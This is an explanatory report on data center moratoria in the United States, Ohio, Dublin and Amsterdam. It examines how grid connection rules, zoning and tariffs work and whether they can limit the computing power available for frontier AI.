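# Local data center moratoria and their use as a limit on frontier AI computing power

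## How a data center gets power, water and permission

A data center moratorium is a temporary official halt on new data centers. Depending on who imposes it, a planning office stops accepting applications, an agency stops approving them, or an electric utility stops connecting new sites. Governments and utilities in Europe, Asia and North America have imposed moratoria, mostly because of strain on the grid, the water supply and the neighbors. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counted 603 local restrictions in 445 US counties by October 2026. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), an open inventory of such measures, reports that they usually last 6 to 12 months and are usually meant to allow time to study the effects and write permanent rules.

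The same kind of building houses the chips that companies use to develop and run their most capable AI models. Some people who want advanced AI to slow down therefore see refusing a building permit as a way to limit the computing power available for it. Whether a county's vote can have that effect depends on how data centers get electricity and permits.

### What a megawatt buys

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) defines a data center as a physical facility that houses and runs large computer systems. A bank may own one for its own records, smaller firms rent space in shared ones, and cloud companies run networks of them. Industry analysts call a site "hyperscale" if it has at least about 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet. That threshold is now low. Project Bolt, a proposal in Pennsylvania, could have up to five million square feet in 18 buildings.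 Local rules often set their thresholds in megawatts instead, such as the 20 megawatts used by Birmingham, Alabama.

A megawatt (MW) measures the rate at which a site draws electricity, and the figure quoted for a data center is normally the most it may draw at once. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Data centers run close to steadily, so a site drawing 100 MW uses about 0.88 terawatt-hours in a year, or half a percent of what all US data centers used in 2023. Most of that national total had little to do with AI. Even in 2026, Gartner (2026), a technology research firm, expects servers built for AI to use only 31 percent of data center electricity worldwide. The rest goes to conventional servers, other equipment and cooling. A moratorium on data centers in general affects all of these uses as well as AI.

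Some of a data center's electricity goes to cooling and other overhead instead of its computers. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total electricity use divided by what its computers use, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 across the sites in its survey, and 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight. New large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower. The Congressional Research Service says cooling could take 38 to 40 percent of a site's electricity. That implies a PUE above 1.6, which fits older buildings better than the ones now in dispute.

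The number of AI chips in a megawatt follows from a short calculation. The chip here is Nvidia's B300, which by January 2026 made up most of the AI computing capacity the company was selling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware.) In a GB300 server, the usual housing for that chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the power at 1,944 watts per chip, including the chip's share of the server's other parts. Further computing equipment in the building adds about 14 percent. For the largest operators Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 at peak load. So:

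1,944 W × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 2,660 W per chip

1,000,000 W ÷ 2,660 W ≈ 376 chips per megawatt

A site at Birmingham's 20 MW threshold would hold about 7,500 of these chips and cost about $600 million, at Epoch AI's typical figure of $30 billion per gigawatt. With a PUE of 1.4, which Epoch AI uses for other operators, a megawatt runs only 322 chips. For comparison, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had about 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 GW two years earlier.

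The number of chips per megawatt is a poor guide to computing power over time, though, because fewer chips can still do more computing. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a server maker's product page, fits 1,152 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips into 5 MW, or about 230 per megawatt. In Epoch AI's figures for two earlier generations, an H100 chip accounts for 1,453 watts of computing equipment, while a GB200 chip accounts for 2,090 watts and does 2.53 times the work. Switching from H100s to GB200s therefore gives about 1.76 times as much computing for the same electricity. A limit in megawatts slows the growth of computing power without stopping it, because the operator can replace the chips.

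### Training and inference

Training builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it over a long period, while inference runs the finished model for its users. The difference affects where a project can go if a county refuses it. The Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) says that nobody interacts with a model during training, so network delay is irrelevant and the site can be far from any user. Analysys Mason's *The rise of AI is reshaping data-centre infrastructure and site deployment strategy* explains that inference has to answer people in close to real time, which ties it more closely to where the users are. Displacement, the building of a refused project somewhere else, should therefore be easiest for training, which people worried about more capable models would most like to limit.

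A planning board would have trouble writing a rule that separates training models from running them, because the same specialist hardware can do both and the building looks the same from outside. "Training" also doesn't describe most of what developers do with their research chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final runs that produced released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Final runs took 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Three companies are a small sample, but if the pattern is general, a developer short of chips could cut a good deal of other work before giving up a final run.

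"Frontier compute" covers all of these uses, both training and inference, for the most capable models. It is a minority even of AI computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Land, air and water

Several bodies share responsibility for approving a data center in the United States. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) lists local governments, several state agencies, utilities and sometimes federal agencies, many of them working at the same time. Siting is mostly a state and local matter, and federal involvement varies by project.

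A developer normally needs land-use approval first, which the city or county controls. *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, from AGC, the trade association of American building contractors, lists the usual steps. The developer may need a rezoning, a finding that the project fits the locality's long-term plan, and a special use permit, each of which may require hearings. Officials then review a detailed site plan for traffic, drainage, noise and similar issues.

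Residents have more say when a project needs the rules to change. In Utah, a project that already complies with the zoning code gets an administrative review, generally without a hearing. A rezoning requires a decision by the local government. Many codes predate large data centers, and *The Infrastructure Equation (2026)*, a policy paper on Georgia, describes counties improvising over whether to classify one as a warehouse, an industrial site or a utility. Such a county risks having to treat a very large electricity user as an ordinary warehouse. Under a zoning moratorium, the county stops taking applications while it writes a category for data centers. Morton (2026), in *The Rack Report*, a law firm's newsletter, describes study periods of 45 days to a year in which planners draft rules on issues such as setbacks, generator noise and who pays for grid improvements.

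A moratorium often doesn't stop the project that prompted it. Many pauses cover only new applications, and a permit fixes a developer's rights under the rules in force when officials issue it. Miklian recounts that Birmingham's 180-day pause applied to facilities of 20 MW or more whose developers applied after March 3, 2026, and that two projects already in permitting went ahead under the old rules. Some counties doubt that they can legally impose a pause. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to impose one after hearing legal concerns about their authority. A state can also take the decision away from local governments, which is called preemption. In Utah, for example, the Military Installation Development Authority, a state body, replaces the ordinary city or county process with its own plans inside its project areas.

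State agencies handle most air permits, partly under powers delegated by federal law. Nearly every large data center keeps backup generators, usually diesel, and these can require a permit. In Utah, emitting 5 tons a year of a regulated pollutant such as nitrogen oxides triggers a full review. Some projects must first monitor the local air, which can add about a year, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft permit. A developer that plans to run the whole site on its own gas turbines will probably need this approval for its main power supply too.

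Residents worried about a data center's water use may find no state water permit to object to, which is one more reason these disputes end up at the zoning board. In Utah, a project that buys from an existing water supplier usually needs no review by the state's water rights division. Only a new or altered water right requires public notice and a 20-day protest period. Discharging wastewater directly into a river or the ground may require a separate permit, with its own comment period, but a site that uses the city sewer deals with the sewer utility. A state can still intervene by suspending permits across all its agencies, which affects even sites that their own county has welcomed.

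### The grid connection and its price

A data center with zoning approval and permits still needs electricity. According to the Congressional Research Service, the developer can buy it from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant that delivers through the utility's wires, or generate it at the site. A site that uses the utility's wires needs a grid connection agreement, a contract that lets it draw up to a stated amount of power from the public network. The utility grants the agreement under the supervision of a state commission in the United States or a national regulator elsewhere. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech (2026)* notes that Ireland's regulator adopted a new connection policy for data centers because their fast-growing demand affected the security of the electricity system.

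A halt at this stage doesn't need a council vote and can cover a whole region at once. But developers can avoid it by generating power on site, which requires an air permit instead of the utility's permission. Some developers say this is faster than waiting for the utility, and the plans for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, included 360 MW of gas turbines beside the data center.

Control over grid connections in the United States is also shifting. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, with the stated aim of getting power to those users faster. According to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*, FERC had never before asserted jurisdiction over the connection of retail customers,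 which was historically left to the states. The operators originally had 60 days to respond, but Howland (2026) reported in August that FERC had extended the deadline to mid-November.

The last approval concerns price. The state commission must approve a utility's tariff, which is the schedule of charges and conditions for a class of customers. The utility AEP Ohio stopped connecting new data centers in March 2023, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* (2025). It applied for a special data center tariff in May 2024. AEP, the parent company, said the halt protected the grid and other customers while the state considered the rules. In July 2025 the state's utility commission, PUCO (2025), approved the tariff and told AEP Ohio to lift the moratorium as soon as possible. Approval of the new tariff was in effect the moratorium's exit condition, meaning what had to happen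 for it to end.

AEP Ohio's tariff requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. They must also show that they can afford it and pay a fee if they cancel. During the moratorium, 50 customers had asked for 30 GW. Afterwards, requests stood at 5.6 GW, according to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The utility says the tariff drove off "tire kickers", speculative applicants who might never have built anything, so the difference should not be counted as 24 GW of lost data centers.

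### Why computing power is a handle on AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. It argues that four properties make computing power, or "compute", easier to govern than the other main ingredients of AI, chiefly data and algorithms.

Large-scale AI computing can be detected from outside because it takes thousands of chips in buildings with heavy cooling and power equipment. Epoch AI finds these sites in satellite images by looking for fans, rows of generators and substations, then estimates their size with the help of local permit files. As of December 2026, it estimated that it had located 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent.

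Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user. Two users cannot use the same capacity at once, whereas a published algorithm can spread at almost no cost. Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and can be counted. Epoch AI's worldwide total passed the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips by January 2026. Only a few companies supply advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips and depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch company ASML. At the time of their paper, Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data center graphics chips. Epoch AI's later count also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, but the number of suppliers is still small.

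The paper uses these properties to derive possible policies, including reporting requirements, a chip registry and measures to change the overall pace of AI progress. Its authors disagree about which are desirable. They also say the approach is limited because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and controls give companies a reason to evade them.

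Zoning and grid connections are not among the mechanisms Sastry and colleagues list for governing AI compute, and they only partly suit that purpose. A county learns of a data center before it is built and knows its size in megawatts. But it can exclude chips only from its own land and has no control over the factories that make them, so the chips' owner can install them elsewhere. A megawatt threshold also covers ordinary cloud computing, whereas Sastry and colleagues advise leaving non-AI compute out of such controls.

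Local moratoria raise two questions, and the answers may differ. The first is whether they reduce frontier compute or mainly change where companies put it. The second is whether the legitimacy of moratoria justified by electricity, water and noise can serve another purpose, such as slowing advanced AI. Legitimacy here means the public accepts that the right people made the rule, fairly and for the reasons they gave.

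## Dublin: refusing grid connections, then setting a price for them

Ireland restricted data centers by controlling their access to the grid, and for four years it did so without officially calling the restriction a moratorium. According to the Central Statistics Office (CSO), data centers used 23 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5 percent in 2015 and more than the 18 percent used by urban households. Ireland's total consumption rose by 8,386 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over those ten years, and data centers accounted for about three quarters of the increase (6,423 GWh).

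### Why Dublin ran out of room

About 97 percent of Ireland's data center capacity is in greater Dublin, according to Philip Lee, an Irish law firm. This is partly because the city had spare grid capacity. *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026), by EirGrid, the national transmission grid operator, explains that heavy power lines built into Dublin in the 1970s and 1980s created this spare capacity, which data centers later used up without much new construction. EirGrid now has contracts with 2 GW of data centers, mostly in that area, while peak demand for the whole island, including Northern Ireland, is about 7.5 GW.

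Ireland's grid is small and has no alternating-current link to the rest of Europe, so a sudden change in demand at one place can shift the frequency across the whole island. When a fault makes the voltage dip, most data centers switch to their own backup supply almost at once, and the lost demand unbalances the system. EirGrid also warns that the oscillating demand of AI data centers could threaten stability, an objection that would apply to any computers that drew power in the same way.

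### The direction of November 2021

By mid-2021 data centers were using about 14 percent of Irish electricity, and EirGrid had raised concerns about the security of the system. That June the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the independent energy regulator, consulted on three proposals (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The CRU's 3 Criteria for the Connection of Data Centres*). According to Philip Lee, the CRU rejected a formal moratorium because it would have contradicted government policy. It instead issued a direction, CRU/21/124, on November 23, 2021.

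The direction told EirGrid and ESB Networks, which runs the lower-voltage distribution network, to assess each data center application against three criteria before processing it:

- **Location:** whether the site was in a "constrained" part of the grid, meaning one short of capacity.
- **Generation or storage:** whether the developer could provide dispatchable power at or near the site, at least equal to the site's demand. Dispatchable means that the grid operator can call on it when needed, which rules out relying on wind or sun alone.
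- **Flexibility:** whether the data center could cut its consumption at the operator's request, both with and without its own generators or storage.

The operator was not to process an application that did not satisfy it on these points. The direction gave the criteria no weights, so a developer could not work out in advance how much generation would make up for a bad location. The two operators had wide discretion, and EirGrid said Dublin would get no new connection agreements until 2028 at the earliest.

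### The dispute over the word

Ministers said this was not a moratorium, which was defensible on paper because the direction banned nothing and an applicant who met the criteria could still receive an offer. In a reply published by the Oireachtas (2022), the Irish parliament, the responsible minister also said that grid connections were the regulator's job and that the minister had no role in them. According to a later reply, published by the Oireachtas (2024), the regulator answers to a parliamentary committee and not to the minister.

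The law firm Philip Lee reports that the operators issued virtually no new connection offers after November 2021, and calls the result a "de facto moratorium". William Fry, another firm, uses almost the same phrase, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *New Large Energy User / Data Centre Grid Connection Policy* uses "effective moratorium". These firms advise developers, who had reason to describe the restriction harshly, but EirGrid's own date of 2028 supports the view that the direction worked as a moratorium, at least in greater Dublin.

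The official wording probably had legal uses too. *Data centres*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that connection policy must not discriminate and that the law prescribes when an operator may refuse a connection. Under such rules, a refusal based on the capacity at one site is easier to defend than a ban on an entire industry. The wording also left the public with nobody obvious to hold responsible, because the minister could point to the regulator and the regulator could point to the grid operators' case-by-case decisions.

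In 2022 the elected council of South Dublin, a county with a large cluster of data centers, adopted a development plan that made them a use "not permitted" anywhere in the county. The national planning regulator objected that this conflicted with government policy, and the planning minister ordered the council to reverse the ban and treat data centers as a use it could consider. The national government thus preempted the council's ban but left the grid restriction alone, probably as much because of the reasons for each measure as because of the institutions behind them. EirGrid could point to overloaded equipment, whereas the council had made a land-use choice that contradicted existing national policy.

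### Gas without the grid

A developer without an electricity connection could still ask for a gas connection. Irish officials call the result an "islanded" data center, which connects to the gas network but not the electricity grid and generates most of its power on site from fossil fuel. Such a site avoids the grid operator's criteria. It also undercuts the climate case for restricting grid connections, because a site on the grid would get some of its power from the country's wind and solar.

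The government has declared islanded sites contrary to national policy, and the regulator repeated this in its December 2025 decision. But Arthur Cox (2025) notes that the decision introduced no new measures for gas connections and promised only a consultation on gas supplies that the network could interrupt. It is unclear how much capacity has taken this route. A policy statement may deter developers who need planning permission, but it doesn't prohibit gas connections.

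### What came online anyway

Irish data centers' electricity use grew by 86 percent during four years of near-total refusal of new grid connections, from 1,069 GWh in the last quarter of 2021, when the direction took effect, to 1,991 GWh in the last quarter of 2025. Averaged over the 2,208 hours in the quarter, their draw rose from about 484 MW to 902 MW, an increase of roughly 418 MW. Mason Hayes & Curran nonetheless write that new data center growth in Ireland "stalled" under the restriction.

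Both accounts can be right, because the direction stopped new contracts but left existing ones in force. In 2021 Capacity, a trade publication, put Ireland's data centers at around 900 MW, with another eight projects totaling 255 MW under construction. Together that is 1,155 MW, which could carry the 2025 load at about 78 percent use. So in principle the whole increase could have come from buildings that were already standing or under construction when the direction arrived, without a single new grid contract. The two sets of figures may not measure capacity in the same way, however, and some contracted sites surely broke ground later.

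Growth in consumption slowed from 31 percent in 2022 to 20 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in each of the next two years. Developers working through a fixed stock of contracts would produce this pattern, but other causes could have contributed. The shortage of space looks like better evidence that the restriction had an effect. According to a Knight Frank report cited by Mason Hayes & Curran, the vacancy rate was 1.3 percent and tenants had already leased 94 percent of the capacity under construction.

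Data centers still use far less electricity than their old contracts allow. If the 2 GW of contracted sites ran at 80 percent of their limits, a rate EirGrid uses in its own examples, they would consume about 14 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, compared with 7.7 TWh in 2025. The CRU forecasts a similar 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31 percent of national electricity, based on demand already under contract. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee heard a higher projection of about 35 percent by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026).

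Those old contracts are the main obstacle to limiting computing power this way. An operator that before 2021 had reserved more power than it needed could keep expanding throughout the period and fill the new halls with AI chips.

### The rules of December 2025

The regulator ended the restriction on December 12, 2025 with its *Large Energy Users Connection Policy*, reference CRU/2025236. The policy requires data centers to bring new power plants, whereas Ohio's condition for lifting its restriction was a tariff that made large data centers pay for power they reserve. The Irish policy applies only to data center applications received on or after December 12. Existing sites keep their old terms, but any added capacity must meet the new rules.

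A month later, the government announced a Large Energy User Action Plan to encourage data centers, partly by steering the biggest ones toward "green energy parks" near renewable generation, as Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* describes. The new connection policy sets the terms on which data centers may grow, and the state had no plan to shrink the sector.

The rules depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power its contract allows it to draw from the grid. This is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are nearly equal to megawatts. Sites below 1 MVA are exempt, though the grid operator still considers their location. Sites from 1 MVA up to 10 MVA must have their own generator behind the meter, large enough to cover their full demand. For sites of 10 MVA or more, the generation or storage must have a separate grid connection and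 meter. Philip Lee says this top tier covers virtually all hyperscale sites and shared facilities. Developers may not split a large project into smaller ones to avoid the top tier.

A large data center must provide new dispatchable generation or storage that matches its maximum import capacity. This can be on site or "proximate", meaning electrically close on the same local network, and several data centers may share one plant. The rules multiply a plant's rated capacity by a de-rating factor, the share of a technology's capacity that the system can rely on when power is short. In EirGrid's example, the factor is 0.863 for gas turbines and 0.056 for wind.

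The plant sells its power into the wholesale market, which adds to the national supply. It must have no limits on its running hours, which rules out the usual emergency diesel generators. In return, the data center is exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, under which the grid operators can order large customers to cut their use in an emergency. Matheson notes that developers are at a disadvantage in the capacity market, which pays generators for being available, because these plants can bid only for one-year contracts, while other new plants normally get ten-year ones.

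The developer must match at least 80 percent of the site's annual electricity use with new renewable generation in the Republic of Ireland, built without the state's existing support schemes. It can build the wind or solar farms itself or contract with someone who does. The regulator had left this requirement out of its draft, and Matheson calls its return "somewhat unexpected". Because the match is measured over a year, a site can burn gas when there is little wind and make up the difference later. The site has six years after it first takes power to reach the target. If it misses the target in the seventh year, EirGrid may cut its import capacity or end the contract.

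The operators must consider whether the site is in a constrained part of the network. They had been judging by broad region, but the regulator asked them to assess each application individually and to regularly publish information on where capacity exists.

### What 100 MW must bring

EirGrid turned these rules into an application process in May 2026. Its *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) includes a calculation for a 30 MVA site, which scales easily to 100 MW. The calculation assumes that the data center averages 80 percent of its maximum demand and that wind turbines average 35 percent of their full output over a year.

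Annual use: 100 MW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours ≈ 701 GWh

Renewable requirement: 701 GWh × 0.8 ≈ 561 GWh

Wind needed: 561,000 MWh ÷ (0.35 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 183 MW

The wind farm earns a small credit against the dispatchable requirement:

Credit for wind: 183 MW × 0.056 ≈ 10 MW

Gas turbines needed: (100 − 10) MW ÷ 0.863 ≈ 104 MW

That calculation assumes the grid can take everything the turbines produce. EirGrid often has to order wind and solar farms to reduce their output because there is too much power or the lines are full, which it calls "dispatch down". A second version of its example subtracts 30 percent from the wind output for this, which raises the wind requirement to 261 MW. EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) instead assumes that a data center runs at its maximum all year and that wind farms produce 40 percent of their capacity, a figure EirGrid itself calls "very optimistic".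 The table adds a harsher case that combines full use with the lower wind output and the 30 percent loss.

| Assumptions for a 100 MW site | Wind needed | Gas turbines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% use, 35% wind output, no dispatch down | 183 MW | 104 MW |
| 100% use, 40% wind output, no dispatch down | 200 MW | 103 MW |
| 80% use, 35% wind output, 30% dispatch down | 261 MW | 99 MW |
| 100% use, 35% wind output, 30% dispatch down | 327 MW | 95 MW |

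The wind requirement nearly doubles from the mildest case to the harshest, but the gas requirement barely changes because wind gets so little credit for reliability. The developer needs about as much gas capacity as the data center can draw, however many turbines it builds. Solar requires more capacity than wind, at 400 MW in EirGrid's simplest example and 430 MW if the grid operator curtails 7 percent of the output.

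Batteries could replace the gas turbines, but recharging them adds to local demand. EirGrid gives the example of a 100 MW data center with a 300 MW storage plant, where local demand could reach 400 MW while the batteries recharge. If that would overload the lines, the site counts as constrained and the application fails.

The developer of a 100 MW site, enough for about 37,600 of Nvidia's B300 chips, must therefore organize at least three projects, which are the data center, the dispatchable plant and the renewable supply. Each needs its own application. The developer must have filed a formal planning application for the data center before EirGrid will hold the compulsory first meeting. The gas plant needs full planning permission before it can enter the queue for a generator connection. A connection offer for the data center takes about seven and a half months if the generators already have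 theirs, and up to 18 months if they apply at the same time. The developer then has two months to accept it, and needs planning permission for the data center that is clear of any court challenge. Once connected, the data center can increase its power draw only as fast as the dispatchable plant comes into operation.

### Where the site could go

A developer that can provide all of this still can't connect in Dublin. EirGrid treats an area as constrained if a new connection would overload any equipment by more than 1 MW, breach its standards for voltage or frequency, or push short-circuit currents past safe limits. It stops any application in such an area. Its May 2026 overview describes greater Dublin as "fully constrained", mainly because short-circuit currents there are already too high. When a fault occurs, nearby generators feed current into it, and the circuit breakers have to be able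 to interrupt that current.

So the new policy requires a data center to bring a generator, which Dublin's network can't accept. Under the 2021 direction, on-site generation had counted in an applicant's favor. Using batteries instead probably wouldn't solve the problem, because EirGrid also has trouble moving large amounts of power across the area without overloading its equipment. The lasting solution is to expand the 400-kilovolt network around the city, but only some of the projects to do this have moved from seeking consent toward construction.

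Outside Dublin, EirGrid's initial assessment found room for perhaps 50 to 100 MW each in the Galway, Limerick and Cork areas, and possibly more if developers put renewable generation at the same point on the grid. The total of 150 to 300 MW is 2.5 to 5 percent of the further 6 GW in which developers have shown interest. Many of the substations already have years of repairs and other connections scheduled, and EirGrid says it is prudent to assume new sites there only from the mid-2030s. The 2025 policy legally ended the moratorium, but a developer without an older contract may notice little difference for most of a decade.

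The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry* (2026) reported industry complaints that connection delays were deterring investors, along with a lobbyist's view that the "stroke of a pen" could solve the problems. A policy change may resolve the paperwork, but it probably would not lower the short-circuit levels in Dublin.

Some developers had already looked elsewhere in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026) reports that a US firm chose County Mayo, in the west, because of the electricity constraints around Dublin. The project lost its planning permission in September 2026 on climate grounds. Rooney, a novelist, had objected more broadly, questioning the value of what data centers do and calling much of it "pointless" advertising. A project near Ennis, in County Clare, won approval in 2024, and The Irish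 Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026) reports that the last attempt to challenge it in court failed. Developers could therefore move projects elsewhere in the country, but they faced planning disputes there instead of Dublin's grid constraints.

A court challenge may overturn or change the new policy. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, brought the case in the High Court in March 2026. They argue that the policy falls short of Irish and EU climate law, partly because it lets a data center take a fifth of its electricity from non-renewable sources. The court began hearing the case in November (The Irish Times, *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy*, 2026). The regulator's lawyers denied any breach and said the regulator's primary role is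 to protect the security of the electricity supply (The Irish Times, *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework*, 2026). If the regulator loses, EirGrid may have to rewrite its connection process, and it has warned developers that they apply at their own risk until the case ends.

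## Amsterdam: land-use limits on a full grid

Amsterdam restricted data centers through zoning, whereas Dublin's limits came from grid connection rules. The municipality of Amsterdam controls what developers may build on its land but not who gets electricity. Since 2019 it has used that power to impose a one-year pause, then a cap on growth, and finally a ban on large new sites. According to the city's current data center policy (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2026), the Amsterdam region has about 71 percent of the country's data center floor space, so these decisions matter for the whole Dutch industry.

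### The pause of July 2019

On July 11, 2019, the councils of Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, each adopted a "preparatory decision", which Dutch councils use to freeze development while they write a new zoning plan. For one year, officials had to hold building permit applications, and owners could not change the use of their land or buildings. Nobody could object or appeal, according to the official notice, Gemeente Haarlemmermeer's *Voorbereidingsbesluit Datacenters* (2019).

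The authorities' reasons were land, electricity and heat. Liander, the local distribution grid operator, calculated that data centers would account for 37 percent of the region's energy consumption by 2030, according to Telecompaper's *Amsterdam Region puts stop to new data centres* (2019). The region also wanted data center operators to give away the heat from their servers so that it could replace gas in heating. Amsterdam already enforced strict efficiency codes, according to DCD, a trade publication, so wasteful buildings were apparently not the problem.

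The Dutch Data Center Association reassured the industry in *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* that the pause did not affect ongoing or pending projects, and that nearby Haarlem, Almere, Aalsmeer and Diemen remained open to new data centers.

### The growth cap of 2020

Amsterdam's council adopted a permanent policy in December 2020. Computable (2020), a Dutch IT magazine, reported that the city did not dare to stop construction completely. Developers could build data centers only in four existing clusters: the port area, the Schinkelkwartier, Amstel III and the Science Park. They had to use energy and water efficiently and make their residual heat available. Their total connection capacity could grow by 67 MVA a year, or 670 MVA by 2030, the lowest option before the council.

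Haarlemmermeer set its own limit of 70 MVA a year. Together the two limits would have let the area's data center industry almost triple in size by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*.

Amsterdam's cap was also far above the growth that Liander had recorded. According to Liander figures reproduced by Gemeente Amsterdam, data centers in the city had contracts for 60 MW in 2010 and 150 MW in 2024, an increase of about 6.4 MW a year, which is a tenth of what the cap allowed. Their peak draw rose from about 50 MW to 100 MW. The comparison is rough, because a site's connection capacity is usually larger than its contracted power, and Liander's figures may omit sites connected directly to the high-voltage grid. Even so, the cap probably did very little to limit growth.

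The policy was also hard to enforce. Amsterdam had more than 450 zoning plans, and some might still contain unused rights to build a data center. Stibbe's *Increasing control of data centre locations* explains that under Dutch law, a municipality may not refuse a building permit for a data center in a general business zone if the project meets the building regulations. To remove the unused rights, Amsterdam needed a new zoning plan for the whole city.

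Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vestigingsbeleid datacenters Amsterdam 2020* (2023), a draft revision from November 2023, added a target design PUE of at most 1.16 for new sites, which is strict even for a large new building. The target allowed some leeway because supplying heat to other buildings can raise a data center's PUE. One operator, Global Switch, objected that a zoning plan could not regulate PUE. The city agreed that some of the sustainability conditions were not matters of land use and replaced the detailed rules in the zoning plan with a general ban.

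### Zeewolde and the national rule

The national government became involved because of a project outside the Amsterdam region's main clusters. Meta planned a five-hall, 200 MW data center at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, and its expected electricity use caused a national controversy. In February 2022 the government imposed a nine-month moratorium on new hyperscale data centers while it wrote planning rules, but DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that the decision did not affect Meta's project.

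The state owned part of the site, which gave the government another way to stop Meta's project. The Dutch Senate voted in favor of reconsidering the project. Meta put it on hold in March 2022, and the government later said it would not sell the land for now, according to DCD.

The permanent rule took effect on January 1, 2024. It covers data centers of more than 10 hectares with a connection of at least 70 MW, and allows new ones only in the municipalities of Het Hogeland, which includes the northern port of Eemshaven, and Hollands Kroon, which includes Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. A March 2019 government strategy had already directed hyperscale sites to Eemshaven and Middenmeer. The rule therefore limits where the largest data centers can be built but does not cap their total power.

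The province of Noord-Holland, which includes Amsterdam, added a rule for smaller sites. Its strategy of January 31, 2022 applies to new data centers larger than 2,000 square meters with a grid connection of at least 5 MVA, according to DLA Piper (2022). Developers may build them only on industrial land in Amsterdam, Haarlemmermeer and Hollands Kroon.

### The grid fills up

On October 18, 2023, TenneT, the national high-voltage grid operator, announced that its network in Noord-Holland was full. It declared "code red" at the end of 2024. In principle, no large user in the province can get a new or bigger connection until about 2032. The shortage is national, with more than 14,000 businesses and about 7,300 households waiting for a new or stronger connection, according to NL Times' *Microsoft data center uses 1% of all Dutch electricity* (2026). In Utrecht, a city south of Amsterdam, the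 strain led to a six-month stop on new connections in 2026.

Three weeks after TenneT's announcement, Amsterdam's council again froze new data centers and expansions. It made the freeze permanent on June 11 and 12, 2025, when it adopted a citywide zoning plan. The plan bans new data centers, and expansions of existing ones, that exceed both 2,000 square meters and 5 MVA. Smaller sites are still possible case by case, and one just below the power threshold could hold about 1,900 of Nvidia's B300 chips.

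Amsterdam's ban on new data centers was meant partly to save the land that grid equipment takes up, even though a new data center could not get power anyway. A municipal study found that limiting data center growth could avoid the need for three substations, which would free about 21,000 square meters. Cables also take up space. A 40 MVA data center normally requires five underground circuits, and Gemeente Amsterdam notes that the city has hardly any land left to allocate. The city wanted to keep room for housing and other uses, and to have grid capacity reserved for them.

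The city also used land scarcity to answer legal objections. Global Switch argued that connection capacity is a matter between a data center and its grid operator, and that the restrictions broke EU rules on services. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Nota van beantwoording zienswijzen bestemmingsplan Datacenters* (2025), which replies to four objections, says that keeping scarce land free of substations is a legitimate planning purpose and denies any breach of EU law. The argument depends on competition for space in a crowded city, so a rural municipality might have more trouble using it.

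Accounts differ on how long the refusal will last. NL Times (2025) reported that the city would look at options for more data centers in 2030, while Computable gave 2035, citing a letter from the responsible alderman to the council. The policy itself covers applications until 2030. If the city accepted applications again then, developers would probably still have to wait for TenneT.

### Projects that kept their rights

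The ban's main exception is for projects whose developers had applied or begun formal talks with the city before December 28, 2023. (Weesp, a town that merged with Amsterdam in 2022, can still consider later applications.) The 2023 draft estimated these earlier projects at about 350 MVA in total. Lowering the growth cap from 670 MVA to 350 MVA therefore did not exclude any project the city already knew about. Building all the exempted projects would add more than twice the power that Amsterdam's data centers had under contract with Liander in 2024.

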